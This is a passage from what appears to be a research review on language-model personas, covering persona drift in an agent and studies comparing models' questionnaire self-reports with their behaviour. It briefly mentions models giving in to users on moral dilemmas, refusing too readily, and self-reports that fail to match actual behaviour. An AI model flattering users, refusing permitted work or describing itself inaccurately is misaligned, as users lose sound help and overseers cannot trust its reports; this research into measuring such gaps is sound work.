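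The same difference appeared after a user corrected the agent. In 13 of the 37 failed sessions, the correction restored normal conversation. Further tests also asked, "who am I talking to right now?" Only 1 of 18 agents that seemed to have recovered answered as Paul, compared with all 17 that still had the description. These counts use a coding scheme that Fraile Navarro revised after the coders disagreed, but the original scheme gave a similar result (0 of 18 and 15 of 17).

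These results support the idea that a model's answers about itself can depend on whether its description is in the system prompt. They also show the reverse of the gap in *Stable Personas*, where the ADHD characters kept describing themselves correctly as their behavior faded. Paul could seem normal in conversation while identifying himself incorrectly.

The comparison is limited because Fraile Navarro tested only one model and asked who was speaking, not how strongly the character had a trait. The remaining system prompt also belonged to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, so the agent still had instructions for a different role. A closer test would copy Ruth's conversation after fifty rounds, delete her description from the copy, and give both versions the same questionnaire. If she scored 1.75 for agreeableness with the description and 3.75 without it, the description would be causing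 the lower score.

### Self-reports and actions

Researchers have compared questionnaire answers with what models do in psychological tasks, as well as with the way a character talks. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) gave 12 models the Big Five Inventory and a self-control questionnaire. (This is a different group from the Han and colleagues who tested for contamination.) The models then decided how many of 32 cards to turn over in a gambling game, associated social groups with good or bad words, stated their confidence in factual answers, and judged moral dilemmas before and after a user disagreed.

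About 24% of the links between a trait and a task were statistically significant. Of those, 52% were in the direction that research on people would predict, compared with 50% expected by chance. Only the largest Qwen model matched the human pattern significantly more often than chance, at 82%.

Han and colleagues then assigned personas to models and tested how well the scores predicted whether a model had one. For an agreeable persona, the standardized coefficient for self-reported agreeableness was between 3.6 and 4.4, depending on the style of prompt. The coefficient for giving in to the user on moral dilemmas was between −0.05 and 0.32. A persona of strong self-control likewise changed the self-report but had no significant effect on risk-taking in the card game.

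These tasks may be too remote from the traits. An agreeable person can be kind to a user and keep the same view of a moral dilemma. Even in people, the correlation between a broad trait and a specific behavior is rarely above 0.20, so a weak correlation in models doesn't necessarily mean the self-report is false.

Several of the same researchers tested that objection in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026). They asked models about the task itself, such as whether the model intended to turn over cards carefully. Across 11 models, the answers had an average correlation of 0.40 with behavior in the card game, the confidence task and the moral dilemmas when the questions and tasks were in the same conversation. The Big Five traits that correlated best with behavior reached only 0.06 to 0.07 on the same tasks.

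Putting the questionnaire and the task in separate conversations lowered the correlation between self-report and behavior from 0.67 to 0.53 for the confidence task, but from 0.47 to −0.07 for giving in to the user. The correlation for giving in apparently existed only when the model's answers were in the same conversation, which suggests that the questionnaire influenced the behavior. Leaving the questionnaire in the conversation during a drift study could therefore bring the character's behavior into line with its self-report and hide the gap the study was meant to measure.

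Kocielnik and colleagues also tried 30 character descriptions. In 75% of model-task combinations, the descriptions made self-reports more stable across conversations than changes to the sampling settings and system prompt did. But they didn't restore the link between self-report and behavior in any model that had lost it.

Self-reports can also disagree with observers when the questionnaire is written for language models. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) wrote 300 items about the habits of language models, such as refusing too readily or adding disclaimers, and gave them to models with no assigned persona. The five resulting scales were highly reliable, with a Cronbach's alpha of at least 0.93, but their average correlation with human ratings of the models' replies was only 0.09. LLM judges agreed with the human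 raters much better, with an average correlation of 0.51. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) found that for several traits, the more strongly models endorsed a statement, the less they generally showed the corresponding behavior in situational tests.

Agreement between a self-report and an LLM judge isn't enough to validate either, as one scale in the Contreras study illustrates. On responsiveness (how well a model adapts to and engages with the user), self-reports had a correlation of 0.53 with the LLM judges' ratings but only 0.18 with people's. The difference was just significant (p = 0.04) and could be due to chance, since it comes from 25 models and one of several scales. If it is real, self-reports and LLM judges' ratings may both reflect an idea of a good assistant that people reading the same replies don't share. In a drift study, a character's self-report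 and the LLM judge's ratings could then both show no change even though a human reader noticed one.
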